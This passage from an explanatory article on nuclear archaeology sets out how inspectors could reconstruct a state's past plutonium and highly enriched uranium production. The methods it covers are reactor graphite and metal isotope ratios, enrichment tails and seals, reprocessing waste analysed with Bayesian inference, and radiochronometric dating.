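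If inspectors sampled the invented state's intact core with an error of 7 percent, the uncertainty in the state's expected stock would fall from 531 kg to 394 kg. If enough engineering records survived to reduce the error to 2.55 percent, the uncertainty would fall to 221 kg, below the 308 kg achievable with the state's original logs.

Some errors should cancel when the estimates for a country's reactors are added together. Wood and colleagues calculate that if the estimates for thirteen Russian reactors were independent and each accurate to within 5 percent, their total would be accurate to within 1.4 percent. They admit that the errors would not be fully independent. In their breakdown, uncertainty about cross-sections accounts for nearly all of the 2.55 percent error, and a wrong cross-section would bias every estimate made with the same element in the same direction. If that error were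 common to all the reactors, the total could be off by about 2.4 percent however many reactors the inspectors sampled. That would be about 3.5 tonnes of the roughly 145 tonnes Russia produced, less than half of the present uncertainty of 8 tonnes.

Core samples also cannot show how much plutonium the state recovered from the fuel. Reprocessing at Hanford recovered roughly 95 to 99 percent, depending on the batch, which leaves an uncertainty of 1 to 2 percent of production.

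Damage and repairs can mislead an analyst too. Russian operators lined the fuel channels with graphite sleeves about a centimetre thick and replaced them from time to time, so a piece of sleeve would show only part of the reactor's history. Cooling water also leaked in several Russian cores. It could have left fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios in the graphite, which would then appear to have received fewer neutrons than it did. Inspectors can avoid both problems by drilling deep into the blocks and staying away from damaged areas, but they need to know where those areas are.

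### Heavy-water reactors and the tritium problem

Savannah River's reactors, which made about a third of American plutonium, used heavy water instead of graphite as the moderator, so the moderator leaves no permanent solid to sample. In *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, Gasner and Glaser (2011) proposed using isotope ratios in the metal supports and other parts of the core, and tested the idea with calculations for a generic reactor. In a 2014 review, Wood and colleagues reported trials on metal from research reactors in Michigan and Georgia, and a proof of principle for heavy-water reactors. By then, nobody had done a test comparable to Trawsfynydd's on a heavy-water production reactor.

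Even a perfect fluence measurement may leave plutonium production uncertain, because operators can use spare neutrons to make something else. Heavy-water reactors in the United States also made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that raises the yield of nuclear weapons. Tritium forms when lithium-6 absorbs a neutron. The fluence in the steel can be much the same whether lithium or uranium absorbed the spare neutrons. Fetter concluded that inspectors could check only whether the declared amounts of plutonium and tritium together fit the fluence.

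A small false claim about tritium could hide a lot of plutonium. A plutonium atom is about 80 times as heavy as a tritium atom but takes the same number of neutrons to make. By claiming 1.2 kg of tritium it never produced, a state could account for the neutrons that went into 96 kg of plutonium, or a dozen significant quantities. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so after 50 years just 6 percent of a genuine batch would remain. The state could say the rest had decayed, and inspectors would have little to measure.

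*Nuclear Archaeology to Distinguish Plutonium and Tritium Production Modes in Heavy-Water Reactors* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser, 2018) describes it as crucial to confirm that a reactor declared as a tritium producer was not making plutonium. Until inspectors have a proven way to do this, records of lithium targets and tritium shipments will matter as much as samples from the core.

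### Uranium-234 in enrichment tails

An enrichment plant has no neutron flow to change its structure, so Fetter looked instead at the tails, where a third natural isotope, uranium-234, can indicate what the plant was making. Uranium-234 is lighter than uranium-235, so it moves into the product even faster. Making HEU takes a longer chain of separating stages than making reactor fuel, and the longer chain draws more uranium-234 out of the tails.

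For a plant that feeds in natural uranium and leaves 0.2 percent uranium-235 in the tails, Fetter calculates that the tails contain 7.2 parts per million of uranium-234 if the plant made fuel enriched to 3 percent, and 6.4 if it made HEU enriched to 90 percent. Modern instruments can easily measure that difference of about 12 percent. But an analyst also has to know how much uranium-234 was in the feed, which varies between ores. This is because uranium-238 decays to uranium-234 through thorium and protactinium, which water can carry away from the uranium before the decay is complete.

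In *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, Sharp (2013) simulated 5,000 sets of tails from plants making either 4 percent fuel or 93 percent HEU, then tried to tell them apart without knowing the exact uranium-234 content of the feed. The official range for natural uranium is 50 to 59 atoms of uranium-234 per million. With that range, the test gave the wrong answer for about a quarter of the possible ores. An analysis of ore from many mines had found a narrower range of 51 to 54 per million, and with that range there were no errors.

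Samples of the ore, the unused feed or the enriched product could settle whether a particular plant made HEU or reactor fuel. Inspectors could also weigh the tails. For the same amount of separation work, a plant making HEU leaves a smaller mass of tails than one making reactor fuel. Hiding tails could therefore make fuel production look like HEU production, but not the reverse. However, the calculation requires knowing the plant's capacity, which Sharp considers probably impossible to establish to within 10 percent without relying on the state's own information.

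A state could also disguise the tails. Sharp calculates that mixing two parts of tails from weapon-grade production with one part from enrichment to 1 percent would imitate tails from producing 4 percent fuel. But the state would have to obtain the extra tails and explain the larger total, and tests of the uranium's age might expose the mixture. These checks work best for a small programme with one plant and most of its tails intact, such as South Africa's.

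Large programmes are much harder to check. American plants exchanged partly enriched uranium, sometimes produced several enrichments at once and used uranium from reactor fuel as feed. They later re-enriched tails to extract more uranium-235, including more than half of the relevant tails at Paducah in Kentucky and substantial portions of those at Oak Ridge and Portsmouth. This changes the isotope ratios and mixes material from different years. Up to 10 percent of American tails may also have gone into munitions.

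In 2008 the United States finished building two plants to convert the remaining half a million tonnes of tails to a more stable oxide. Conversion preserves the isotope ratios, but the chemical processing makes it very hard to establish when the tails left the enrichment plant. Without dates, analysts can't match a container to a declared period of production. Sharp warned in 2013 that useful measurements of these tails would be nearly impossible within 20 years. He knew of no plans to convert Russia's remaining tails, although he thought Russia had probably re-enriched even more of its tails than the United States had.

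### Deposits and plastic seals

Researchers have looked for traces of past production in the enrichment plants themselves. Over half of the world's highly enriched uranium came from gaseous diffusion, according to a 2014 article in the arms control journal Science & Global Security. In a diffusion plant, pumps push uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. Over time, solid uranium particles settle in the barriers and other equipment.

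Philippe and Glaser (2014), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants*, asked whether these deposits could be used to reconstruct a plant's history. They modelled the capacity of a reference plant, calculated how much uranium would collect in its tubular barriers over time, and assessed techniques for examining it. Crews decommissioning diffusion plants have found large deposits, but estimating production from them is difficult because the analyst has to know how quickly the particles settled under the plant's operating conditions.

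Wood and colleagues report related work on centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. In the laboratory, they exposed a metal sample to two batches of the gas with different isotope ratios, and could distinguish the batches at different depths in the corrosion layer. But if a layer stops growing after long use, later production may leave little trace.

Measuring radiation damage in plastic seals could avoid some of these problems. Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, studied PTFE (Teflon), which plants can use for gaskets in their pipework. Uranium in the gas emits alpha particles that penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and break its long molecules. The shorter pieces crystallise more readily, so a damaged sample, once melted, gives off more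 heat as it solidifies than an undamaged one.

Uranium-234 is responsible for most of the radiation, and its share of the uranium rises with enrichment. The dose therefore depends strongly on what the plant was making. The team fired helium ions, which are the same as alpha particles, into PTFE film and used the measurements to estimate the effect of a year's exposure in centrifuge pipework:

| Gas in the pipe | Heat given off on solidifying (joules per gram) |
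|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| 5% uranium-235 | 20.5 |
| 20% uranium-235 | 22.9 |
| 90% uranium-235 | 27.3 |

The differences were statistically clear, but a single gasket cannot show whether the plant made a little HEU or a lot of reactor fuel. The plant would have to make about 280 times as much 5 percent uranium as 90 percent uranium to cause the same damage. Samples from several points in the plant could show which it made, since enrichment changes from one point to the next.

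Connick and colleagues also shaved PTFE into slices about a micrometre thick and measured how the damage changed with depth. A state could try to fake a gasket with an ion beam, but a beam travelling in one direction leaves a different pattern from gas that emits particles in all directions. The plastic deeper than 20 micrometres is undamaged, so it can be used for comparison.

The work is promising, but the samples came from a laboratory accelerator, not from a plant. A gasket that has spent decades in corrosive gas may have aged in other ways. An operator could also have replaced it halfway through the plant's life, so that it would record only later production. The team estimates that in centrifuge plants the damage would keep building up in the same way for about a century of weapon-grade enrichment, so the method should be able to cover long histories there. Diffusion plants ran at higher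 pressure, so their seals would have received higher doses, and the team hasn't yet shown that the method works for them.

### Cores under concrete and clay

Radioactive decay is a minor problem for most of this evidence. In 50 years, calcium-41 loses about 0.03 percent of its atoms and uranium-234 about 0.01 percent. The titanium isotopes used at Trawsfynydd are stable. Nickel-63 loses 29 percent, but an analyst who knows when the reactor shut down can correct for that. Connick and colleagues describe the changes in PTFE as irreversible.

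Dismantling is a far greater threat. Breaking up a core doesn't change the isotopes in a graphite block, but it can destroy the information about where the block sat. Position matters because a block from the edge of a heavily used reactor might have the same fluence as one from the centre of a reactor that ran much less. Wood and colleagues warned in 2002 that complete disassembly would make production much harder to reconstruct. If the blocks also go to different disposal sites, inspectors may have to rely on waste from reprocessing instead.

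Crews have sealed in place, rather than demolished, most of the American and Russian production reactors whose fate is public, mainly because of cost and radiation safety. Filling each of two Savannah River reactors with concrete cost about $73 million, compared with an estimated $250 million for full demolition. The table shows the reactors' condition, drawing on an account up to 2022 in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International and, for Mayak, the site near Ozersk in the Urals, on a 2002 survey by Wood and colleagues.

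| Reactors | Condition | What inspectors could sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford B | Museum | Graphite core, without a cocoon around it |
| Hanford C, D, F, DR, H, N and K East | Sealed under steel roofs between 1998 and 2022 | Graphite cores, after opening the seals |
| Savannah River P and R | Full of concrete since 2011 | Metal core parts, by cutting through the concrete |
| Savannah River C | Fuel basin full of concrete; closure planned | Metal core parts, if still in place |
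| Savannah River K and L | In use as stores for plutonium and used fuel | Metal core parts, unless the conversion removed them |
| Seversk, five reactors | EI-2 closed with clay by 2015; work on the other four under way | Graphite behind the clay, and samples from the 1990s |
| Zheleznogorsk AD and ADE-1 | Concrete and clay barriers, begun in 2015 and 2020 | Graphite behind the barriers |
| Zheleznogorsk ADE-2 | Museum since 2021 | Graphite core, probably the easiest to reach in Russia |
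| Mayak, five graphite reactors | Defuelled, with intact cores, in 2002 | Graphite cores, if still accessible |

The magazine's account doesn't make clear whether Hanford's K West reactor has been sealed. According to the magazine, all but one of the site's reactors have been sealed, and B is a museum, but K West is not on its list of completed cocoons.

Cocooning a Hanford reactor encloses the core and its shielding in a weatherproof shell. The graphite remains in a known position, but reaching it costs more. Wood and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a demonstration at K East would be much cheaper before the reactor was cocooned, which they expected within about a year. Workers did not finish sealing it until 2022.

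The concrete and clay used to fill a reactor are hard to remove. At Zheleznogorsk, each reactor needs about 8,700 cubic metres of concrete and 37,000 of clay. Inspectors could in principle drill through to the graphite, but they would have to establish exactly where the drill had gone. The filling might also contaminate the surface of the graphite blocks with calcium and other elements in their natural ratios, as leaking water could.

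The reactors at Seversk are especially important because they made about 68 of Russia's 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, according to the estimates that Wood and colleagues use. The ADE-2 museum reactor at Zheleznogorsk made another 16 tonnes. Inspecting it would be a useful test but could not replace measurements at Seversk.

Before three reactors at Seversk were filled with clay, researchers from the Moscow State Engineering Physics Institute took hundreds of graphite samples from them. They did this to plan the decommissioning, but the samples are also suitable for verifying plutonium production with the isotope ratio method. If the institute still has the samples and reliable records of where each came from, inspectors could avoid a great deal of drilling.

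Diffusion plants have less chance of surviving as evidence. Philippe and Glaser note that every one had shut down by June 2013 and that some were already being decommissioned. They included three that made HEU for weapons, K-25 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Capenhurst in England and Pierrelatte in France. An analyst would want to examine a plant's uranium deposits, but cleanup crews treat them as contamination. After a crew has removed the equipment, inspectors can use only the barriers and seals that someone has kept and any remaining tails. At Oak Ridge, a substantial portion of the tails went back through the plants.

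### What to save before demolition

The amount of material needed from a reactor is small. Wood and colleagues based their 7 percent estimate on about 30 samples, each a few centimetres long. Sampling also costs little compared with closing a reactor. The 90 samples from Trawsfynydd cost £90,500. At Hanford, sampling a closed reactor would have cost nearly $1 million in 1995, mainly because of radiation protection and the need to remove metal liners from the channels.

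The samples would be much weaker evidence without a record of where they came from. A dishonest state could take all of them from the edge of the core, where the fluence is low, and label them as central. Inspectors should therefore choose the positions themselves and watch the drilling. They would also need the reactor's dimensions, its shutdown date, the fuel design and a list of areas damaged by leaks. If both sides kept sealed duplicates, neither could later swap the samples unnoticed.

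A state may refuse graphite sampling because the analysis would reveal how much plutonium it made. Russia's total was still a state secret when seven Russian institutes met in Moscow in 2001 and concluded that the graphite method had substantial technical merit. More than a decade later, nobody had formally applied the method, and Seversk was preparing to fill its reactors with clay. A government that wants to keep its total secret could let inspectors collect and seal the samples but postpone the analysis until a treaty required it, since the isotopes would hardly change in the meantime.

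For an enrichment plant, the equivalent would be a set of barriers and gaskets from different stages, labelled with their positions and installation dates. Connick and colleagues need only tiny slivers of plastic, so even a working plant could provide them. Sharp recommends measuring tails before anyone re-enriches them, not mixing tails from different years, and perhaps sealing the containers. Samples of the original feed would also be useful, because without them an analyst might mistake a difference between mines for a difference between reactor fuel and HEU.

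## What reprocessing waste still shows decades later

Reprocessing leaves a liquid waste that contains nearly everything the reactor made except the plutonium. A state can demolish a reactor and a reprocessing plant in a few years, but it may have to look after this waste for decades. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* points out that inspectors may still be able to reach the waste after the facilities that produced it are gone.

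*Examining Reprocessing Waste to Help Estimate Past Plutonium Production* (Göttsche, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Tietze-Jaensch, 2017) proposes measuring the waste when a reactor core has no permanent parts to sample or inspectors cannot reach them. Waste samples had already helped IAEA inspectors find in 1992 that North Korea's plutonium declaration was incomplete.

The method mainly concerns plutonium, because enrichment plants split no atoms and so leave no fission products. Schalz and Göttsche have begun to study whether reactor waste could also help reconstruct HEU production, according to a 2025 German Physical Society (DPG) conference programme.

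### How the isotopes reflect a reactor's history

The make-up of used fuel depends on the type of reactor, how long the fuel spent in it and how long ago it came out, as the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) explains in *Doing Research Today for the Arms Control of the Future* (2024). An analyst measures the isotopes with a mass spectrometer and works out all three from the results.

The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 can be used to estimate burnup. Fission produces caesium-137 directly, so the amount grows in proportion to burnup. Caesium-134 forms only when caesium-133, another fission product, absorbs a neutron. Because the caesium-133 has to build up first, the amount of caesium-134 grows roughly with the square of the burnup. The ratio therefore roughly doubles when the burnup doubles.

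The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 rises with burnup, then falls after the fuel leaves the reactor because caesium-134 decays much faster. A low ratio could therefore mean low burnup or a long wait, and the analyst needs other isotopes to tell which. The amounts of stable isotopes, such as neodymium-142, depend on burnup but not on the waste's age. The type of reactor also matters, because graphite, heavy water and ordinary water slow neutrons differently, which changes how readily each kind of nucleus absorbs them.

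The table shows how much of each nuclide remains as the waste ages.

| Nuclide | Half-life | Left after 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-134 | 2.07 years | 3.5% | 0.004% | Under 0.000001% | Detecting recent reprocessing |
| Europium-154 | 8.6 years | 45% | 9% | 0.8% | Dating, and separating old batches from newer ones |
| Strontium-90 | 28.8 years | 79% | 49% | 24% | Dating over about a century |
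| Caesium-137 | 30.1 years | 79% | 50% | 25% | Dating over about a century |
| Plutonium-240 (traces left in the waste) | 6,560 years | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | Burnup, from its ratio to plutonium-239 |

### Lost dates and lasting burnups

Caesium-134 decays first. If a state claimed to have stopped reprocessing 30 years ago, a measurable amount in its waste tank would be strong evidence of a later campaign, meaning another round of irradiating and reprocessing fuel. But if the state claims to have stopped 45 years ago and the secret campaign was 30 years ago, almost no caesium-134 is left whether or not the claim is true, so an inspector can't use it to test the claim.

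After 60 years, less than a hundredth of the europium-154 in reprocessing waste remains. Strontium-90 and caesium-137 are still plentiful then, but they decay at almost the same rate. The ratio of strontium-90 to caesium-137 falls by only about 6 percent over those 60 years, so it gives hardly any information about the waste's age.

Caesium-137 can still provide a date if the analyst compares it with stable caesium-133, but for a tank that holds waste from several campaigns, this gives only a kind of average age. Suppose a tank contains two batches, one 10 years old and one 30 years old, which started with equal amounts of each nuclide. About 65 percent of the caesium-137 remains, as it would in a single batch 19 years old. About 27 percent of the europium-154 remains, as in a single batch 16 years old. No single batch could match both results, so the analyst knows that the tank holds a mixture.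 Fifty years later, only about 0.5 percent of the original europium-154 would be left, making this test much harder.

Evidence of burnup lasts far longer, even when it comes from short-lived isotopes. Caesium-134 decays to barium-134, which is stable and comes from almost nothing else in the fuel. After all the caesium-134 has decayed, the barium-134 still indicates how much caesium-134 the reactor made. It no longer gives a date, because that requires some remaining caesium-134 for comparison.

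### A hidden campaign in a shared tank

Göttsche simulated a state that declared one plutonium campaign and hid another. The declared campaign, 10 years ago, had a burnup of 1.8 megawatt-days per kilogram of fuel (MWd/kg) and produced plutonium containing 92 percent plutonium-239. The hidden campaign, 30 years ago, had a burnup of 0.8 MWd/kg. Its plutonium contained 96 percent plutonium-239, which made it better suited to weapons. The state put the waste from both campaigns into one tank, 40 percent from the declared campaign and 60 percent from the hidden one.

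The simulation used a model of the K reactor at Savannah River to calculate how much caesium-137, europium-154, strontium-90, molybdenum-95 and neodymium-142 the inspectors would find. It assumed a 5 percent error in each value. The task was then to use these five measurements to recover five unknowns: two burnups, two ages and the proportions of the mixture.

Nobody can simply run a reactor simulation in reverse, so the method uses Bayes' theorem:

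**probability of a history, given the waste ∝ probability of the waste, given that history × prior probability of the history**

The prior is what the analyst believes before measuring anything, perhaps based on operating records. The computer calculates the waste that each of many possible histories would have left, spending most of its time on histories whose calculated waste is close to the measurements. Göttsche used 40,000 such calculations per run. The result is a range of probable values for each unknown.

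In the first run, the analyst had no records and allowed any burnup from 0 to 3 MWd/kg and any age from 0 to 50 years. The method still distinguished the two campaigns and recovered all five unknowns. In the second run, the analyst accepted the state's records of the declared campaign, which put the burnup between 1.7 and 1.9 MWd/kg and the age between 9 and 11 years. This reduced the errors for the hidden campaign by roughly 30 to 50 percent, because the records fixed most of the declared fuel's contribution and left fewer ways to explain the rest.

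Göttsche's group had earlier tested the method on a similar mixture, with the analyst already knowing the age of the waste. The method gave a burnup of 0.87 ± 0.16 MWd/kg for a batch whose true value was 0.8, and 1.78 ± 0.14 for one whose true value was 1.83. It estimated the low-burnup batch's share of the mixture at 37 ± 10 percent, and the true share was 41 percent.

Errors of that size would leave real doubt about the amount of plutonium. If the declared campaign in Göttsche's case had used 100 tonnes of fuel, the hidden one would have used 150 tonnes. At about a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, that fuel would have yielded 120 kg, or 15 significant quantities. An error of 0.16 MWd/kg in the burnup would make that figure uncertain by 24 kg, before counting any error in the proportions. Inspectors could be confident that the state had hidden a campaign but still not know how many bombs'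 worth of plutonium it had made.

The case would also be harder to solve if inspectors took their samples 30 years later. The declared waste would then be 40 years old and retain 4 percent of its europium-154, while the hidden waste would be 60 years old and retain 0.8 percent. If inspectors could no longer measure europium-154 well enough, they would have four measurements for five unknowns. Good records of the declared campaign could make up for the missing measurement, but by then the records might also have been lost.

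### Larger tests on simulated waste

A single worked case could succeed by luck. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) tested the method on 600 simulated samples, each from a single batch. The samples came equally from three types of reactor: a graphite reactor modelled on North Korea's, a pressurised light-water reactor and a pressurised heavy-water reactor. The method had to identify the reactor and estimate the fuel's burnup, age and original enrichment, as well as the reactor's power density.

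The method identified the reactor correctly in all but two cases; it was wrong in one and could not decide in the other. In 573 of the 600 cases, the true values of all four quantities fell within the method's 95 percent probability ranges. Very wide ranges could also have contained the true values, but these were generally much narrower than the ranges the analyst started with.

Even so, the test conditions were favourable. Full reactor simulations are slow, so Jung and colleagues trained a fast statistical approximation on their results, then used it both to create the test samples and to interpret them. An error in the reactor model would therefore have affected the samples and their interpretation equally and gone unnoticed. The simulated waste was also at most about 27 years old, while much of the world's military waste is at least twice that age.

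Mixtures were harder to analyze. The team simulated pairs of batches from a light-water reactor, in 190 combinations of burnup, age and proportion. The method generally worked if at least one batch had a high burnup, but it mostly failed when the burnups were 1.5 and 3 MWd/kg. This is a serious weakness, because low burnup is typical of plutonium made for weapons. The results still showed that both burnups were low, assigning 99 percent probability to values below 15 MWd/kg.

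The method succeeded on Göttsche's mixture, which also had two low burnups. The assumptions may explain much of the difference. The 2024 study assumed errors of 10 percent instead of 5, considered burnups up to 50 MWd/kg instead of 3, and used a different set of isotopes.

Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, chose isotope ratios suited to low burnups and simulated a harder mixture. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of fuel. Outsiders do not know whether its operators replaced the whole core during a 1989 shutdown or left it in place until 1994. One tank could therefore contain waste from five or six cores, all with burnups below 1 MWd/kg.

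When the analyst started with wide ranges, the method recovered the burnup of each of the five batches but not their ages, because the chosen ratios were not sensitive enough to age. When the analyst started with the narrow ranges that outsiders can derive from the reactor's known operating periods, measuring the waste added little information. The result is still useful for checking a declaration, since it shows that the measurements are consistent with it.

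The team then gave the method false information by setting every allowed burnup range too high. The results clustered at the lower limit of each range, a sign that the true value was below it. An inspector who saw that pattern could ask the state to explain its figures.

To decide between five cores and six, the team withheld one isotope ratio at a time and checked how well each history predicted it. The correct history scored higher in both tests. The waste measurements changed the plutonium estimate only slightly, from 81 ± 3 kg to 79 ± 2 kg when the simulated operators had left the first core in place until 1994, and to 83 ± 3 kg when they had replaced it in 1989.

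Those totals also depend on knowing how much fuel each core held. Isotope ratios give the burnup, and therefore the plutonium per tonne of fuel, but not the number of tonnes. Suppose the invented state made its declared 5,000 kg of plutonium from 5,000 tonnes of fuel at 1 MWd/kg, and secretly processed another 100 tonnes in the same way during the same years. This would yield an extra 100 kg of plutonium and leave every ratio unchanged. To detect it, inspectors would have to measure the total fission products in all the tanks to better than 2 percent.

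### Checks against real fuel and waste

Testing against real material has only just begun. Figueroa and Goettsche described early tests in *Nuclear Archaeology Based On Measurements Of Reprocessing Waste* (2021). The tests used laboratory measurements of isotopes in used fuel, taken from the international database SFCOMPO, and analyses of high active raffinate, the liquid waste from reprocessing, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Karlsruhe.

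By 2026 the method was called the Bayesian Reprocessing Waste Analysis Method (BRAM). In an abstract in DPG's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), Jung reports using SFCOMPO data to correctly reconstruct the operating parameters of two real reactors, a Magnox reactor (a British graphite-moderated type) and a pressurised light-water reactor. Jung calls this a first step towards validation and gives no error figures.

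These checks matter because the measurements are independent of the model. But SFCOMPO contains data on used fuel, often from a known position in a known fuel rod, whereas a sample from a waste tank has been through a chemical plant and may contain material from hundreds of tonnes of fuel. Agreement with the database therefore supports the reactor physics but doesn't test assumptions about what happens to the waste afterwards.

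Unruh and Göttsche are trying a different statistical technique, normalizing flows, which they describe in DPG's *An Overview of Physics and Disarmament Research in Germany* (2026). Normalizing flows are neural networks that learn a reversible transformation between a simple probability distribution, such as a bell curve, and a complicated one. Given the isotopes in a sample, the network produces a distribution of possible burnups and ages. That distribution can have several peaks, which may correspond to waste from different campaigns in the same tank.

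A network can produce a convincing peak in the wrong place, so Unruh and Göttsche check how often the true value falls inside the predicted range. A 90 percent range should contain it about nine times out of ten. They also separate the peaks with a clustering algorithm and compare the probability in each peak with the corresponding campaign's share of the waste. Their abstract describes these checks but gives no accuracy figures, so it is too early to say whether the networks do better than the older method.

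### Mixed tanks, glass and burial

Each batch added to a tank adds another burnup, age and proportion to work out, so a tank with two batches has five unknowns and one with ten has 29. Measuring more isotopes can help only if each provides different information. Göttsche, Figueroa and Frank (2019), in *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Archaeology*, expected that combining records with measurements could improve estimates at least for small programmes. For programmes as large as the American or Russian ones, an analyst would probably have to group many batches and estimate only average values.

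The simulations also assume that a sample has the same composition as the whole tank. In a real tank, some elements dissolve while others settle as sludge, so a sample from the top may contain plenty of caesium but very little strontium. Comparing isotopes of the same element largely avoids this problem, because such isotopes have almost identical chemistry. It doesn't help if the sludge has formed layers and the sample misses the oldest one. Chemicals from the plant can also change the ratios, for example if operators added natural gadolinium to prevent an accidental chain reaction.

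In American tanks, residue clings to corroded steel and collects in hard-to-reach places. Göttsche cites a 2000 National Academy of Sciences report that concluded thorough direct sampling was impractical. European countries keep their waste in a different chemical form that is easier to measure. Some American waste did not stay in tanks. At Hanford, one crib, a structure for draining liquid waste into the soil, may have received 150 kg of plutonium instead of the 27 kg once assumed.

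A state could also keep the waste from a secret campaign in a separate tank, so that samples from the declared tanks would match its false declaration. To detect this, inspectors would need to trace the plant's pipes and compare the volume of waste with the amount of fuel, which is much easier while the plant is still standing.

Many countries turn liquid waste into glass to make it safer to store, a process called vitrification. The heat does not change the atomic nuclei, so the isotope ratios within an element survive unless the glass ingredients contain the same element. But operators may blend several tanks before melting, which would mix waste from separate reprocessing campaigns. Once the glass is sealed in a steel canister, sampling it means cutting into a container that gives off dangerous radiation.

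Final disposal would put these canisters hundreds of metres underground, behind barriers meant to stay closed. In another abstract in the DPG programme, Englert considers how inspectors might monitor such a repository with borehole radar, seismic sensors and other instruments, and describes a trade-off between verification and keeping the barriers intact. Such monitoring might show whether someone was tunnelling towards the waste, but it could not replace a laboratory analysis of the isotopes.

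Before it blends or vitrifies the waste, a state could preserve much of the evidence by letting inspectors sample each tank. Unlike sealed graphite, these samples would keep losing information in storage. Less than 2 percent of the europium-154 would remain after 50 years, so a government that wants secrecy would do better to have the samples measured promptly and seal the results.

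## Dating plutonium and uranium by radioactive decay

Inspectors can also date the plutonium and HEU in a state's stores. Some of the atoms decay into other elements, which stay in the material until someone removes them chemically. A laboratory can measure how much of a decay product has built up and calculate from that when a plant last purified the material. This technique, radiochronometry, needs far less than a milligram of material and doesn't depend on the state's records.

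Suppose the invented state declares that it separated its last plutonium 40 years ago, but inspectors find a container of plutonium that a plant purified only 15 years ago. The state must have either made plutonium after its declared end date or reprocessed old stock. Laboratories can usually measure the date of purification well, even in old material, but establishing what happened on that date is often much harder.

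### The age equation

Let P be the number of atoms of a radioactive parent and D the number of atoms of its decay product. Each has a decay constant, λ, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life. The parent decays at a rate λ₁P. The decay product gains those atoms and loses some of its own at a rate λ₂D:

**dP/dt = −λ₁P**

**dD/dt = λ₁P − λ₂D**

If the plant removed all of the decay product when it purified a batch containing P₀ parent atoms, the solution after t years is:

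**D = P₀ × λ₁ ÷ (λ₂ − λ₁) × (e^(−λ₁t) − e^(−λ₂t))**

The laboratory measures the ratio R = D ÷ P. Since P = P₀e^(−λ₁t), dividing by it cancels P₀:

**R = λ₁ ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂) × (e^((λ₁ − λ₂)t) − 1)**

Solving for t gives the age equation, in the form used by Williams, Gaffney and Kristo (2016), in *Radiochronometry Guidance*, a manual from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California:

**t = ln(1 + R × (λ₁ − λ₂) ÷ λ₁) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)**

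Because P₀ cancels, an analyst can date a speck of material without knowing how much the plant purified. It also means the analyst cannot work out that quantity from the date, since a gram and a tonne purified on the same day have the same ratio.

The equation assumes that the plant removed every atom of the decay product and that nothing has since entered or left the material except by decay. Nobody can check the first assumption directly, so Williams and colleagues call the result a model age. Subtracting this age from the measurement date gives a model date.

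### The available clocks

Each pair of parent and decay product is a separate clock. The table shows the clocks laboratories use most for weapon materials, with ratios calculated from the half-lives in the Livermore manual.

| Decay product / parent | Half-life of parent (years) | Ratio after 30 years | Ratio after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americium-241 / plutonium-241 | 14.33 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Uranium-234 / plutonium-238 | 87.7 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
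| Uranium-236 / plutonium-240 | 6,561 | 0.0032 | 0.0064 |
| Uranium-235 / plutonium-239 | 24,100 | 0.00086 | 0.0017 |
| Thorium-230 / uranium-234 | 245,620 | 0.000085 | 0.00017 |
| Protactinium-231 / uranium-235 | 704 million | 0.00000003 | 0.00000006 |

The first four clocks date plutonium and the last two date uranium. A fifth plutonium clock, uranium-238 / plutonium-242, is less useful because most plutonium contains little plutonium-242, and even slight contamination with ordinary uranium adds uranium-238.

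A date is much more convincing when several clocks give the same result. Americium, uranium and plutonium behave differently in a chemical plant, so incomplete purification is unlikely to leave exactly the amounts that would give the same wrong date on every clock.

### How precise the americium clock is

Plutonium-241 usually makes up less than 1 percent of weapon-grade plutonium, but it provides the most sensitive clock because it decays so quickly to americium-241. The two isotopes have half-lives of 14.325 and 432.6 years, which give decay constants of 0.0484 and 0.0016 per year. If a sample contains equal numbers of americium-241 and plutonium-241 atoms, their ratio R is 1 and the model age is 14.5 years. This is about seven weeks longer than the half-life of plutonium-241 because a little of the americium has also decayed.

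An error in the ratio leads to an error in the age:

**error in age = error in R ÷ (λ₁ + R × (λ₁ − λ₂))**

The next table applies this to a 1 percent error in the ratio. The last column shows the error from a different source, americium left in the plutonium sample. Americium-241 and plutonium-241 have almost the same mass, so a mass spectrometer counts any leftover americium-241 as plutonium-241. Laboratories separate the two elements chemically before measuring them, and the column assumes that 0.1 percent of the americium stays with the plutonium.

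| True age (years) | Ratio | Plutonium-241 left | Age error from a 1% error in the ratio | Age error from 0.1% of the americium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 86% | 10 days | Under 1 day |
| 30 | 3.2 | 23% | 59 days | 19 days |
| 60 | 16 | 5.5% | 73 days | 117 days |
| 100 | 110 | 0.8% | 77 days | 2.2 years |

A 1 percent error in the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 changes the calculated age by at most about 78 days, however old the plutonium is. But keeping the error to 1 percent is difficult, because after 60 years there are sixteen americium atoms for every remaining plutonium-241 atom, and even a tiny amount of leftover americium distorts the count.

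The half-life also adds some uncertainty. *A New Evaluation of the Half-life of 241Pu* (Wellum, Verbruggen and Kessel, 2009) used measurements spanning 30 years to obtain a value of 14.325 ± 0.024 years, which corrected the previous one. The remaining uncertainty changes a 60-year age by about 38 days. An error in the half-life would shift every laboratory's result in the same direction, so repeating the measurement elsewhere wouldn't reveal it. Williams and colleagues recommend reporting the measured ratio along with the date, so that others can recalculate the age if the half-lives are revised.

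### Tests on plutonium of known age

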